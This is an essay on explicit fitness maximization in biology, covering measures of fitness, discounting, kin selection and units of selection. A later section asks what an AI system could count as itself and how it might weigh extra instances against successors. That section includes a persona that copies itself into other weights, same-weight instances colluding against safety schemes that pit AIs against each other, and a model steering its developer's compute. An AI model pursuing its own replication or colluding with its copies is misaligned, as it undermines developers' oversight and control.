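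Brandon rejected long-term measures because selection "has no foresight". Abrams replies that short-term probabilities already contain the long-term ones. In a population of three A's and two B's, each animal's probabilities of leaving no offspring, one, two and so on determine the probability of every possible population in the next generation. Repeating the calculation gives the probabilities for any later generation. Pence and Ramsey make a similar point about uranium, whose half-life describes what will happen over thousands of years even though each atom's decay does not depend on the future. In any case, an explicit fitness maximizer does have foresight, so Brandon's objection would not stop it from using a long-term measure.

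However, the agent has to choose the period. A biologist can choose it by deciding which change to explain, but the agent is deciding what to bring about, and the instruction to maximize fitness over a period does not specify which period. The definition also depends only on which type is ahead, not on how far ahead it is, so an agent that followed it would prefer a 51 per cent chance of a tiny lead to a 49 per cent chance of an enormous one. Abrams accepts that other questions, such as how fast a type will take over, need other measures.

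An agent may also be unable to raise its own fitness. Takacs and Bourrat quote Ramsey's view that fitness depends on all the lives an organism could have lived, and so stays constant whatever happens to it. If that is right, the agent has to compare its plans by how many descendants it would have if it followed each one.

Abrams's work on conditional fitness allows such comparisons. Takacs and Bourrat illustrate it with two types of animal that may come across a rare, nutritious food. One type survives better if it finds the food, and the other if it does not. Takacs and Bourrat object that these conditional values can conflict, leaving it unclear whether selection is happening. This is a problem for biologists who want a single description of the population, but it matters less to an agent, which can base its calculation on everything it knows about its own situation.

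### Persistence

An agent could try to ensure that it has some descendants, rather than as many as possible. The biologist John Thoday defined fitness in 1953 as the probability that a unit of evolution will survive for a given long time, such as 10^8 years. In 1984 William Cooper proposed the expected time to extinction. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard also argued for persistence in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008). The quaking aspen supports his view. A whole grove can grow from a single root system, and it can spread and survive for thousands of years with hardly any seedlings, so a count of offspring would miss most of its success.

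Thoday's measure needs a stated period, and Pence and Ramsey object that any period is arbitrary. They ask why an event one year before the period ends should affect fitness when an event one year after does not. Abrams adds that, under this measure, if the whole population dies out before the period ends, everything in it had a fitness of zero and natural selection never took place.

The choice of period can also reverse the agent's decision. Suppose a lineage on an island has a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year. It could move to a safer island, where the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, but it would have a 10 per cent chance of dying out on the way. Staying gives it a better chance of surviving for five years (95 per cent against 90), but moving gives it a better chance of surviving for 100 years (81 per cent against 37). The two plans are equally good over a little under 12 years.

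Cooper's measure, expected time to extinction, does not require choosing a time period, but very unlikely outcomes can dominate it. Abrams points out that one type can have a longer expected time to extinction than another only because it has a small chance of lasting trillions of years, even if the other is more likely to survive the next million years. Pence and Ramsey object that the standard measures of fitness, such as lifetime output and growth rate, cannot be calculated from the expected time to extinction. This objection would not matter to an agent that wanted only to last, but such an agent would hardly be maximizing what biologists usually measure.

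These objectives can diverge widely. Suppose two lineages start with one member each. The growing lineage doubles every year but has a 5 per cent yearly risk of a disaster that kills all its members. The constant lineage stays the same size and has a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of such a disaster.

| Measure | Growing lineage | Constant lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected size after 100 years | 7.5 × 10^27 | 0.90 |
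| Probability of surviving 100 years | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Expected time to extinction | 20 years | 1,000 years |
| Pence and Ramsey's F | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes expected size would choose to grow. It would then have about a 1 in 170 chance of having any descendants after a century, but if it had any, there would be about 10^30 of them. An agent that maximizes persistence would stay constant. Pence and Ramsey's formula gives both plans a score of 0, or 1 if a small number replaces zero, so an agent that used it would have no reason to prefer either. By Abrams's definition, the growing lineage is fitter over any period up to 13 years, and the constant lineage is fitter over 14 years or more, when the growing one has probably died out.

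Selection also doesn't always favour the lineage that is more likely to survive. If 1,000 constant and 1,000 growing lineages start out, about 905 constant lineages and six growing ones will remain after a century, and almost every living individual will belong to those six. But a growing lineage's probability of surviving 1,000 years is about 5 × 10^−23, so we should expect only constant lineages to remain by then, unless an astronomical number of growing lineages started out.

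Growth and persistence conflict here because each disaster kills the whole lineage. Suppose instead that each member independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaving no offspring and otherwise leaves two. The lineage might die out in its first few generations, but after that it has too many members to lose them all by bad luck, so its chance of surviving indefinitely is about 95 per cent. An agent that wants to persist should therefore begin by multiplying when risks are independent, but may have to give up growth for safety when they are shared.

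### How evolution values the future

A fitness maximizer also has to decide how much to give up now for a later benefit. Economists describe such choices with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which delay reduces a benefit's value. At 2 per cent a year, a benefit delayed by about 35 years loses half its value.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers tried to derive the human discount rate from natural selection. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considers a mother who can either consume a resource now or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds when she reaches her mother's present age. At that age the resource will help the daughter survive and breed as much as it would help the mother today. But the daughter inherits only half of her mother's genes, so a rare gene that makes mothers invest has only an even chance of being in the daughter who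 benefits. Selection therefore favours the investment only if it at least doubles in value over a generation. In a growing population it must do better than that, because a birth in a larger population has less effect on how common a gene is. The break-even interest rate is

i = (ln 2)/T + ρ

where T is the length of a generation and ρ is the growth rate of the population. Rogers takes T to be 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, and ρ to be about zero, since the human population grew very slowly until the last few centuries. This gives 2.4 per cent a year, which he considers close to actual long-term interest rates.

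Rogers predicts that the discount rate will vary with age and delay when a benefit may go to the investor herself or to any of several relatives. A 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit by about 6 per cent a year if it is five years away, but by an average of about 3 per cent a year if it is 20 years away. One reason is that most of her childbearing years are ahead, so surviving now does more to pass on her genes than surviving at 40. For benefits more than 50 years away, the rate is about 2 per cent at every age.

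Robson and Szentes (2008) showed in a comment on the article that the 2 per cent rate does not follow, because mothers have daughters at different ages. If a woman is 20 when her daughter is born, the resource has to double in 20 years, which takes growth of 3.5 per cent a year. If she is 30, it has to double in 30 years, which takes only 2.3 per cent. No single interest rate can make both women indifferent between consuming and investing, so most mothers do best to invest either nothing or as much as possible. Rogers also counted all newborns as equally valuable, although daughters who will inherit more have better prospects, and he ignored the chance that a daughter dies before she receives anything.

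Robson and Szentes constructed an example in which parents save for their daughters, but the daughters use the savings when they are younger than their parents were. Evolution then favours no transfers of the kind Rogers considered. The rate at which parents trade present for future resources still reflects the halving of relatedness, but it also depends on how much extra resources improve survival at each age. The match between Rogers's figure and observed interest rates is therefore not good evidence for his theory.

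Later models also differ on how patience changes with age. Rogers expected young adults to discount short delays fastest and children to discount them slowly. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* predicts a U-shaped pattern, with higher discount rates at both ends of life.

An agent that copies itself whole has a relatedness of one to its copies. The ln 2 term in Rogers's equation comes from a relatedness of one half, so for this agent it becomes ln 1, which is zero, and only population growth remains. In his 1997 post, Hanson similarly reported that asexual reproduction selects for minimal discounting, while sexual reproduction in a stable population selects for discounting by a factor of two per generation. He added in a follow-up that he thought the asexual analysis was the same for beings that clone themselves, design their offspring or never age.

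Giving up sex would not necessarily make a lineage more patient, since sex may well increase patience. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, find that sex leads parents to favour their own survival over that of their offspring, because each offspring carries only half of each parent's genes. Adults who are more likely to survive have more reason to care about their own future.

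The same authors work out a simple asexual case. An individual divides a resource I between breeding at age one, where it uses x, and breeding at age two, where it uses the rest. It survives from age one to age two with probability p, and u gives the number of offspring that a given amount of the resource produces. The type's yearly growth factor λ then satisfies

λ² = λ × u(x) + p × u(I − x)

They show that the division that maximizes λ also maximizes u(x) + (p/λ) × u(I − x). An offspring produced at age two is therefore worth only p/λ as much as one produced at age one, because the parent may not live to have it, and an offspring born a year earlier could have produced λ offspring of its own by then. The discount rate is thus the death rate plus the rate of population growth.

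An agent that copies itself can be very impatient. If the number of copies doubles every year and each copy has a 5 per cent yearly risk of deletion, a copy made next year is worth less than half as much as one made today. Once the population stops growing, a copy made next year is worth 95 per cent as much as one made today.

The agent may be able to remove even the 5 per cent. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that reproduction can partly or fully offset the effect of an individual's risk of death on the discount rate, but that the risk of human extinction always remains part of the rate. A copy that expected deletion could leave its resources to an identical copy, which would use them for the same purpose. It would then need to discount only for population growth and for the risk that all the copies disappear together. With no growth and a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, a benefit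 would lose half its value over about 690 years, compared with a single generation for Rogers's mothers.

These rates apply to agents that care about how many descendants they have. An agent that only wants its line to exist in 100 years has no reason to discount within the century or to care what happens after it. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, removing year 90's risk raises the chance of lasting the century as much as removing year 5's. An agent that maximizes its expected time to extinction would rather remove year 5's risk, because its line may not reach year 90.

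## Whose copies count

An agent that wants more descendants, or a longer-lasting line, has to decide what counts as a descendant. In biology, this question is part of a long debate about the unit of selection, the kind of entity whose differing success drives evolutionary change. Biologists have proposed genes, organisms and groups. What helps one usually helps the others. A swift deer, for example, spreads its genes and enlarges its herd. But some genes spread while harming the animals that carry them, and a maximizer would then have to choose between the genes and the animals.

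### Genes, bodies and groups

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), Lewontin pointed out that molecules, cells and whole populations, as well as organisms, can meet his conditions for natural selection (variation, differences in reproduction and inheritance). He described an experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues copied RNA molecules in a test tube, using an enzyme and a supply of building blocks. Copying errors produced new variants. With a chemical that slows copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and one variant every 2.0 minutes, although without the chemical both doubled every minute. Lewontin also gave the example of tumours, whose cells divide faster than the surrounding normal cells and crowd them out.

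In the 1970s Richard Dawkins introduced two terms to distinguish the candidates. A replicator is anything that gets copied, and a vehicle is something, such as an animal's body, that houses replicators and helps propagate them. The DNA in a hen's egg is a replicator that can have an endless line of descendants, while the DNA in her wing is a replicator whose line ends when she dies. The hen herself is not a replicator, because no chick is a copy of the whole hen.

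The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) distinguishes four questions that biologists have often confused: which entities interact with the environment as wholes, which get copied, which acquire adaptations, and which benefit in the long run. An explicit maximizer has to answer the last question, and biology does not settle it. Dawkins regards genes as the long-term beneficiaries because copies of them survive and because they start the causal chains that build bodies. But a person can accept Dawkins's causal account and still care more about their children than about their genes.

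*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses a fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, in which the choice matters. Some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying the Y chromosome, so they produce far fewer working sperm and father only daughters. Suppose an ordinary male fathers 50 daughters and 50 sons, while a male with the variant fathers 70 daughters.

| What we count | Ordinary male | Male with the variant |
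|---|---|---|
| Offspring | 100 | 70 |
| Copies of his X chromosome | 50 | 70 |
| Copies of his Y chromosome | 50 | 0 |
| Copies of a gene on any other chromosome | 50 | 35 |

A male that deliberately maximized his number of offspring would get rid of the variant if he could, but one that maximized copies of his X chromosome would keep it. Lewontin reports that the variant does not take over, because females with two copies of it reproduce less.

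He also describes selection at three levels in house mice. Certain genes get into more than their fair share of a male's working sperm, so they spread. But mice with two copies of such a gene die or cannot breed, and a small population can die out if all its members have two copies.

Multilevel selection is selection at several levels at once, and its best-known application is to altruism. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober wrote in 1994 that altruists lose to non-altruists within each group, but that groups of altruists beat other groups. Suppose everyone leaves two offspring plus five times the share of altruists in their group, except that altruists leave one fewer. In a group with 80 altruists among 100 members, each altruist leaves five offspring and each of the others leaves six. In a group with 20 altruists among 100, each altruist leaves two and each of the others leaves three.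 The altruists do worse in both groups, but across the two groups the 100 altruists leave 440 offspring and the 100 non-altruists leave 360, because most of the altruists live in the group that does well.

If the groups never mix, this success does not last. The altruists' share of the whole population rises from 50 per cent to about 62 per cent after three generations, then declines to below half by the seventh. Altruists can keep succeeding only if they keep ending up together, for instance because groups regularly break up and re-form among similar individuals.

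In *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures* (2015), the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat argues that apparent conflicts between levels of selection come from measuring fitness over different periods. He uses sex as an example. Asexual animals outbreed sexual ones because they do not have to make half their offspring male, but asexual species tend to die out sooner. This looks like selection for asexual individuals and against asexual species. Bourrat replies that biologists measure the success of individuals over a generation or so, when the environment hardly changes, and the survival of species over long periods, when it changes a great deal. He argues that if we followed the descendants of asexual individuals through the same changes, they would do badly too. On his view there is only one process of selection, and levels are a convenient way of dividing it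 up.

Okasha disagrees, arguing that a group's success depends on its members' traits but not necessarily on how much they reproduce. For example, the number of children a person has does not depend on how many cells are in their body. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, answers that bodies have a limited size, so in the long run a type of cell can multiply only if there are more bodies. He makes an exception for groups that can grow without limit, such as species.

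If Bourrat is right, some disputes about whose copies count are really about the time horizon. A tumour cell out-reproduces its neighbours for a few years, but a cell that maximized its descendants over centuries would protect the body, especially the eggs or sperm. A longer horizon does not settle every case, however. The Y chromosome of a fruit fly with the X variant leaves no copies over any horizon.

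### Counting relatives

A gene can also spread by making its carrier help relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. William Hamilton worked out the conditions in 1964. His measure, inclusive fitness, starts with an individual's own offspring and adds its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours helping if

r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is one half, so a cost of one offspring is worth paying if the sibling gains more than two. For first cousins r is one eighth, and the cousin has to gain more than eight.

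The sum must leave out the help that the individual receives, because otherwise it counts the same help twice. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, go through a simple version of Hamilton's model in which this is easy to check. Suppose each animal leaves ten offspring without help, a gene makes its carriers give up two offspring so that a sibling can have three more, and a fifth of the population carries the gene. Half of a carrier's siblings have the gene by shared descent, and a fifth of the rest have it anyway, so a carrier's sibling has a 0.6 chance of being a helper. A non-carrier's sibling has a 0.1 chance.

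A carrier therefore leaves 10 − 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 9.8 offspring on average, a non-carrier leaves 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 10.3, and the gene declines. Inclusive fitness gives the same difference, half an offspring. It excludes the help received and credits the carrier with half of the three extra offspring its sibling has thanks to the carrier, so the carrier's total is 9.5 and the non-carrier's is 10. If we counted both the help the carrier gives and the help it receives, its total would be 11.3 against 10.3, and we would wrongly predict that the gene spreads.

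Hamilton's model treats help from others as part of the environment. An agent can do the same when its choice doesn't affect how much help it gets. But if it gets help in return for a favour, that help results from its own action and reduces the fitness it loses by doing the favour.

All this assumes that effects add up, so that helping has the same cost and benefit whatever everybody else does. Lehmann and Rousset also describe a model in which it does not. Each animal sacrifices itself with some probability z and then leaves no offspring, and its sacrifice helps a neighbour to have more. If z is the same for all of them, each leaves on average a number proportional to

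(1 − z) × (1 + a × z)

where a measures how much a sacrifice helps. An animal that receives a lot of help has more offspring to lose by sacrificing itself, so the cost rises with z, and the benefit falls because some of those who receive help sacrifice themselves anyway.

Suppose a = 5 and neighbours are full siblings. If no animal sacrifices itself, a slight increase in one animal's probability of doing so costs it one unit of reproduction for every five its sibling gains, and selection favours the increase. If every animal sacrifices itself with probability 0.4, the cost and the benefit are both three, and selection favours less sacrifice. At 0.2, the cost is two and the benefit is four, and selection favours no change. An agent that worked out Hamilton's rule once and never recalculated would therefore go wrong as others changed their behaviour.

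Biologists have argued about how much this matters. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked the theory in *Nature*, writing that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". A rebuttal signed by 137 researchers followed in March 2011 (Birch and Okasha 2015). Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild also replied that the rule holds very widely.

Birch and Okasha concluded that the two sides were discussing different versions of the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the critics treated b and c as fixed payoffs in a particular model, which requires weak selection and effects that add up. The defenders treated them as averages calculated from the whole population by regression (fitting a straight line to data), so their version covers almost any case. Most researchers in the field use a third, approximate version, which neither side was discussing.

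An agent would need to be careful with the defenders' version, because the averages describe how helping and reproduction are correlated in the current population, which may differ from what one more act of help would cause.

Biologists also dispute whether inclusive fitness is what organisms maximize. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wrote in 2011 that nobody had clearly stated "what should be maximized and for which process". West and Gardner (2013) described inclusive fitness as the objective of an organism's social behaviour. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, called it a "limited concept". Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, accept the long-standing criticism that other quantities, such as the number of offspring, also predict how gene frequencies change, but they try to widen the range of cases that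 inclusive fitness can cover.

Which helper gets credit for which copy matters less to an explicit maximizer than to biologists. If the maximizer can forecast how many copies each of its plans would leave, it can simply compare the totals. Hamilton's rule would save it work where effects roughly add up. Either way, it would still have to know what it wanted copies of.

### One purpose or several

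Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) treats an evolved thing as an agent only if it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal. Most organisms come close to meeting this condition. Each of an animal's two copies of a gene normally has an even chance of getting into a given sperm or egg, so neither copy can spread at the other's expense, and both do best when the animal reproduces successfully.

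Parasites can break this unity. Okasha describes ants infected with a liver fluke, which forage normally by day but climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp themselves to the tip, where a sheep may eat them. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. No single goal explains all the ant's behaviour, because the foraging serves the ant and the climbing serves the fluke. Groups usually fail Okasha's test too, because their members compete with one another, though he makes an exception for groups that closely resemble a single organism.

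The philosopher Robert Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that unity comes in degrees. Cheating genes are so common that perhaps no organism is perfectly unified, and we still treat people as agents even though they often want incompatible things. He gives the example of red fire ants. Workers with a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it, probably recognizing them by smell. A biologist could describe this as the strategy of a gene that eliminates its rival, but could equally say that the workers want those queens dead. Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can settle which description to use. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, similarly judges the concept by its usefulness to biologists.

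Okasha asks when biologists may talk as if an organism had a goal. An explicit maximizer really has one, and could keep that goal even if some of its traits worked against it, just as a person with a tapeworm can still want children. But disunity would be a problem for an agent that tried to find out what to maximize by asking what its traits had evolved to promote. The infected ant and the fruit fly with the X variant would each get two answers.

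Firms are often less unified than animals. Suppose a family owns a company with 20 bakeries, and a rival offers to buy the brand and the recipes, planning to open 100 shops under the same name. If the family accepts and closes the company, the legal entity disappears, the family gets richer, and the brand has five times as many shops. The company's routines, such as its way of training bakers, survive only if the rival adopts them or former employees take them elsewhere. A manager told to maximize the firm's fitness could not decide whether to sell without knowing whether the owners meant the legal entity, the family, the brand or the routines.

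A franchise copies its brand and routines into shops that other people own. Firms can bring the interests of their parts closer together, for example by paying managers in shares, which works somewhat like the even chance genes get of being passed on in reproduction. A manager with shares gains when the company's value rises, but the shares give the manager no reason to keep the company running if closing it would pay shareholders more.

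### What an AI could count as itself

An AI system can be divided into individuals in more ways than an animal can. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) compares AI systems to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that share a root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, so each trunk is an individual in one sense, but in another sense the whole grove is. It is also unclear whether a cutting planted far away would still be part of Pando, or whether a branch from another aspen would become part of it if grafted on.

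Jan Kulveit lists several things that people may mean by "an AI". They may mean the running instance that takes part in a single conversation, or the model, which includes all the instances that run on the same weights. More broadly, they may mean a model family, such as successive versions that a developer sells under one name. They may also mean a character, or persona, which is a stable personality that a model displays. Kulveit also considers all the leading AI systems together, because developers train them in similar ways on overlapping data.

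In Dawkins's terms, the weights are a replicator and a running instance is more like a vehicle. What the instance learns in a conversation usually isn't passed on unless the developer stores it or trains a later model on it. A persona can also be copied without copying the weights. Kulveit thinks someone could train a different model to reproduce a character fairly well, given enough examples of how it talks. The same weights can also support several characters, so a model that normally plays the polite Claude could play a sneaky one, whom Kulveit names Fraud.

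Weights and personas can therefore conflict, just as the fly's X chromosome conflicts with the rest of the fly. Kulveit had ChatGPT 4.5 write a story in which an AI character asks a user to save their conversations and train a freely available model on them. That training would copy the character but not the original weights.

Some systems have no single set of weights. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), who ask which AI the law should hold responsible for harm, note that what people call one agent is often a group of instances of several models. Training can also reward separate models or instances jointly. The LessWrong post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* points out that a developer could let Claude and GPT take turns in a task and reward them as if they were a single player. The developer could also give two instances of one model different parts of a mathematics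 problem and reward both for the combined result.

By Hamilton's rule, instances with the same weights should help each other whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses, because their relatedness is one. Kulveit warns that safety schemes in which AIs compete may fail if the AIs do not act as separate players. As an illustration, he suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fence. A real fight is hard to produce because one brain controls both hands.

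But instances with identical weights can still have different goals. If each instance wants to keep its own conversation going, two instances will compete for the same computer, even though each contains everything the other could pass on. They will cooperate reliably only if each counts the other's copies as its own.

### A thousand instances or a successor

Suppose a model can influence how its developer uses some computing power over the next year. The developer could run 1,000 more instances of the model, or it could use the model's help to train a better successor with different weights and run 5,000 instances of that. Which option maximizes the model's fitness depends on whether the successor's instances count as copies of the model.

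| What the model counts | 1,000 more instances | A successor |
|---|---|---|
| The instance that is making the choice | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of its exact weights | 1,000 | 0 |
| Instances with its persona | 1,000 | 5,000 if the persona survives training, otherwise 0 |
| Instances in its model family | 1,000 | 5,000 |

If the model cares about its developer, it should recommend whatever serves the developer better, and the number of instances matters only if it helps the developer.

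A reader's comment on *The Pando Problem* describes three views on whether changing an AI's weights produces a new AI. The first is that any change ends the old AI, so a successor would not count as the same one. The second is that an AI survives small, gradual changes, as people do, but not a sudden large one. On this view, the model would prefer a series of small updates to a single big one, even if both produced the same successor. The third is that an AI's identity depends on the kind of mind it is developing into. Two different models could then be the same AI if they would eventually become alike, and a successor might be more fully that AI than the current model is.

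The model could instead count similar descendants partially. If each instance of the successor counts as a fraction r of an exact copy, training the successor is better when r × 5,000 > 1,000, or r > 0.2. This is Hamilton's rule, rB > C, with B = 5,000 and C = 1,000.

But r is not simply the degree of similarity. Human beings share nearly all their DNA, yet strangers have a relatedness of about zero, because relatedness measures how much more two individuals share than members of the population do on average. In Hamilton's model, if a gene's frequency is p in the population and x among a carrier's relatives, then

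r = (x − p) / (1 − p)

We can extend this loosely to a list of traits. If the successor keeps 90 per cent of the model's traits and a typical rival has 80 per cent, r is 0.5, and the 5,000 instances count as 2,500 exact copies. If a typical rival has 88 per cent, r is about 0.17, and they count as only 833. In the second case the model should prefer more instances of itself, although the successor resembles it just as closely. By this measure, a near copy counts for less as rival models become more alike.

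These percentages also depend on how we list the traits, since honesty could count as one trait or be divided into a hundred habits. Biologists can avoid this by following one gene at a time, or by counting offspring regardless of their traits. But counting offspring requires knowing which individuals are offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is hard in colonies, clones and communities of several species, such as termites and the fungus they live with. A successor model may learn from the outputs of several earlier models and from millions of people, so it has no obvious parents either.

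In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that selection favours whole packages of traits, so he does not count making the colour purple more popular as a success in itself. If the genes, habits and tastes that lead people to promote purple decline, purple will probably decline after them. Hanson therefore would not let an agent choose any trait it likes and count its copies.

For the successor, this means looking at which traits survive. Suppose the successor keeps the model's way of speaking but loses whatever made it useful to the developer and disposed it to help train successors like itself. Like purple, the way of speaking will then be common for a year, but the successor will do nothing to pass it on. If the successor keeps the useful abilities and the disposition but speaks differently, the line can continue. The 1,000 additional instances have all of these traits, but if the developer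 retires the model at the end of the year, they will have no effect on what comes next. Hanson's principle therefore favours the successor if it keeps the traits that get models chosen and copied, even if it differs from the model in most other ways.

It is less clear how much of the package an agent can give up. Hanson says it makes sense to discard parts that hinder reproduction, such as genetic diseases and destructive pieces of culture. A model could apply this to any trait if it found a more successful replacement. After enough replacements, its successor might be identical to its strongest rival. If that successor still counted as a descendant, the model could have reached the same result by helping the rival from the start. To avoid this, it would have to keep some trait even when a different one would spread faster, and Hanson's principle does not determine which.

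It is also unclear where the package ends. The model spreads partly because of the developer's engineers, data and customers, so the package that reproduces may be the company with its models, much like Hanson's work teams. The model would then be a part that the package can discard, since the company can replace it with one that sells better and carry on as before.

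## Whether selection maximizes anything when rivals respond

Whether a company's next model sells better depends on what its competitors are selling. In biology, too, a type's success often depends on how common it and its rivals are, which is called frequency dependence. Most of the measures discussed so far treat an agent's surroundings as fixed. But those surroundings include rivals, which selection keeps changing, so there may be no fixed quantity for an agent to maximize.

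### More offspring than the others, fewer than before

Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave three offspring each, and two defectors leave one each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves four and the cooperator none. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each animal leaves more offspring by defecting, whatever its partner does, but both leave more if both cooperate than if both defect.

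If offspring behave like their parents and 90 per cent of the animals cooperate, a cooperator leaves 2.7 offspring on average and a defector leaves 3.7. Defectors leave one more than cooperators in any mixture, so they spread. After ten generations only about 4 per cent of the animals cooperate, and selection alone has reduced the average number of offspring from 2.8 to about 1.1.

A deliberate maximizer in this population would defect in every generation, because cooperating would always leave it with fewer offspring. But a population of such maximizers would average one offspring each, while a population of animals that cooperated by instinct would average three until a defector appeared.

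In the prisoner's dilemma one type wins consistently, but among male side-blotched lizards none does. *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004) describes males that hold territories, males that guard their mates and males that sneak matings. Territorial males spread when most males are guards, guards spread when most are sneakers, and sneakers spread when most are territorial, as in rock-paper-scissors. If selection always favoured the type with more of some quantity, territorial males would need more of it than guards, guards more than sneakers, and sneakers more than territorial males, which is impossible.

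### Birch's four claims

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes four things biologists may mean when they say that selection maximizes fitness. They may mean the average fitness of a population or the fitness of each individual, and in either case they may be describing where selection stops or which way it pushes.

| | Where selection stops | Which way selection pushes |
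|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its average fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises average fitness |
| Individual fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every individual has the feasible traits that maximize its own fitness | Selection reliably moves a population towards that state |

Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, argues that none of these claims implies any of the others. For example, selection might always push a population toward higher fitness but stop before reaching a maximum.

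The prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample to both claims about average fitness, and they can also fail without frequency dependence. The claims hold in models with a single gene, random mating, constant fitnesses and selection only through survival. When several genes affect fitness, offspring inherit new combinations, and a gene that helped a parent may harm its offspring. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a two-gene model in which average fitness falls and the population settles far from any maximum. With frequency dependence, a population can even settle where fitness is at a minimum.

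The claim about individuals at equilibrium holds up better when rivals respond. Once every animal defects, each is doing the best it can given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty for this claim comes from genetics. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause severe anaemia. If people without the variant survive 90 per cent as well as people with one copy, and people with two copies die before having children, selection holds the variant at one in every 11 copies of the gene. Average fitness is at its maximum there, but only about 17 per cent of newborns have the fittest combination, a single copy of the variant.

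The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before it reaches the end of the line, a Nash equilibrium. On this view, the sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop, because a new mutation might one day give resistance without anaemia. Birch replies that this supports the claim only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the right mutations occur, neither of which theory alone can guarantee. The lizards are a problem for the remaining claim, that selection moves a population towards the best individual traits, because no type of lizard stays best.

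### Fisher's theorem

Biologists have often defended the idea that selection raises average fitness by citing R. A. Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to guarantee that average fitness never falls.

In 1972 George Price argued that Fisher was describing only part of the change. Each gene has an average effect, roughly the difference it would make to give a random individual one more copy. As selection makes some genes more common, their average effects may change too. The theorem leaves out this second change. For generations that do not overlap, it reads

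partial change in average fitness = σ_A² / W

where W is the average fitness and σ_A² is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance that comes from adding up the genes' average effects.

Birch pictures selection pushing a population uphill with one hand "while it reshapes the landscape with the other". The prisoner's dilemma shows both effects. If animals copy themselves whole, we can treat each type's number of offspring as its average effect. When 90 per cent of the animals cooperate, cooperators leave 2.7 offspring and defectors leave 3.7. The average is 2.8 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1² = 0.09, so the theorem gives a rise of 0.09 / 2.8, or about 0.03. In the next generation 86.8 per cent cooperate. If each type still left as many offspring as before, the average would rise to 2.83. But all the animals now meet fewer cooperators, so cooperators leave 2.6 offspring and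 defectors 3.6, and the average falls to 2.74.

Fisher thought that a "deterioration" of the environment offset the progress due to selection. Dieckmann and Ferrière point out that this deterioration comes from the changing make-up of the population itself. Birch therefore denies that the partial change is selection's own contribution, since selection also causes the part that the theorem leaves out. Samir Okasha suggests reading the theorem as describing selection in a constant environment, with the mixture of genes counted as part of the environment. Birch answers that where the mixture affects fitness, selection cannot act in a constant environment, because it acts by changing the mixture.

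The theorem therefore does not give a maximizer a goal, because the partial change is what the population would gain if its members were not part of one another's environment.

### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project defends maximization by individuals. It aims to justify biologists in treating an organism as if it were an agent choosing the best of its feasible traits. On the genetic side, Grafen uses an equation due to Price:

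change in average p = Cov(w, p) / average w

Here w is an individual's number of offspring, and p is any score that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions, such as the frequency of a gene within the individual. The covariance Cov(w, p) is positive if individuals with high scores tend to leave more offspring. The other side is an optimization problem like those economists use, with a set of feasible traits and a quantity to maximize, which is the individual's expected number of offspring divided by the population's average.

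Grafen connects the two sides with a pair of concepts. There is scope for selection if the average of some possible score will change in the next generation. There is potential for positive selection if some feasible trait would spread if it were present. He then proves four links:

- If every individual has the best feasible traits, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all individuals fall short of the best by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
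- If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with the quantity.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best feasible traits.

The case for Grafen's approach starts from the fact that organisms are often superbly adapted, which would be hard to explain if selection had no regular connection with maximization. His links between the two need few assumptions about genetics, apply to any set of feasible traits, and hold while selection is still under way. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity maximized. Within his framework, then, a single quantity determines at every moment which genes become more common. He acknowledges awkward cases such as sickle-cell anaemia, but still sees "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization".

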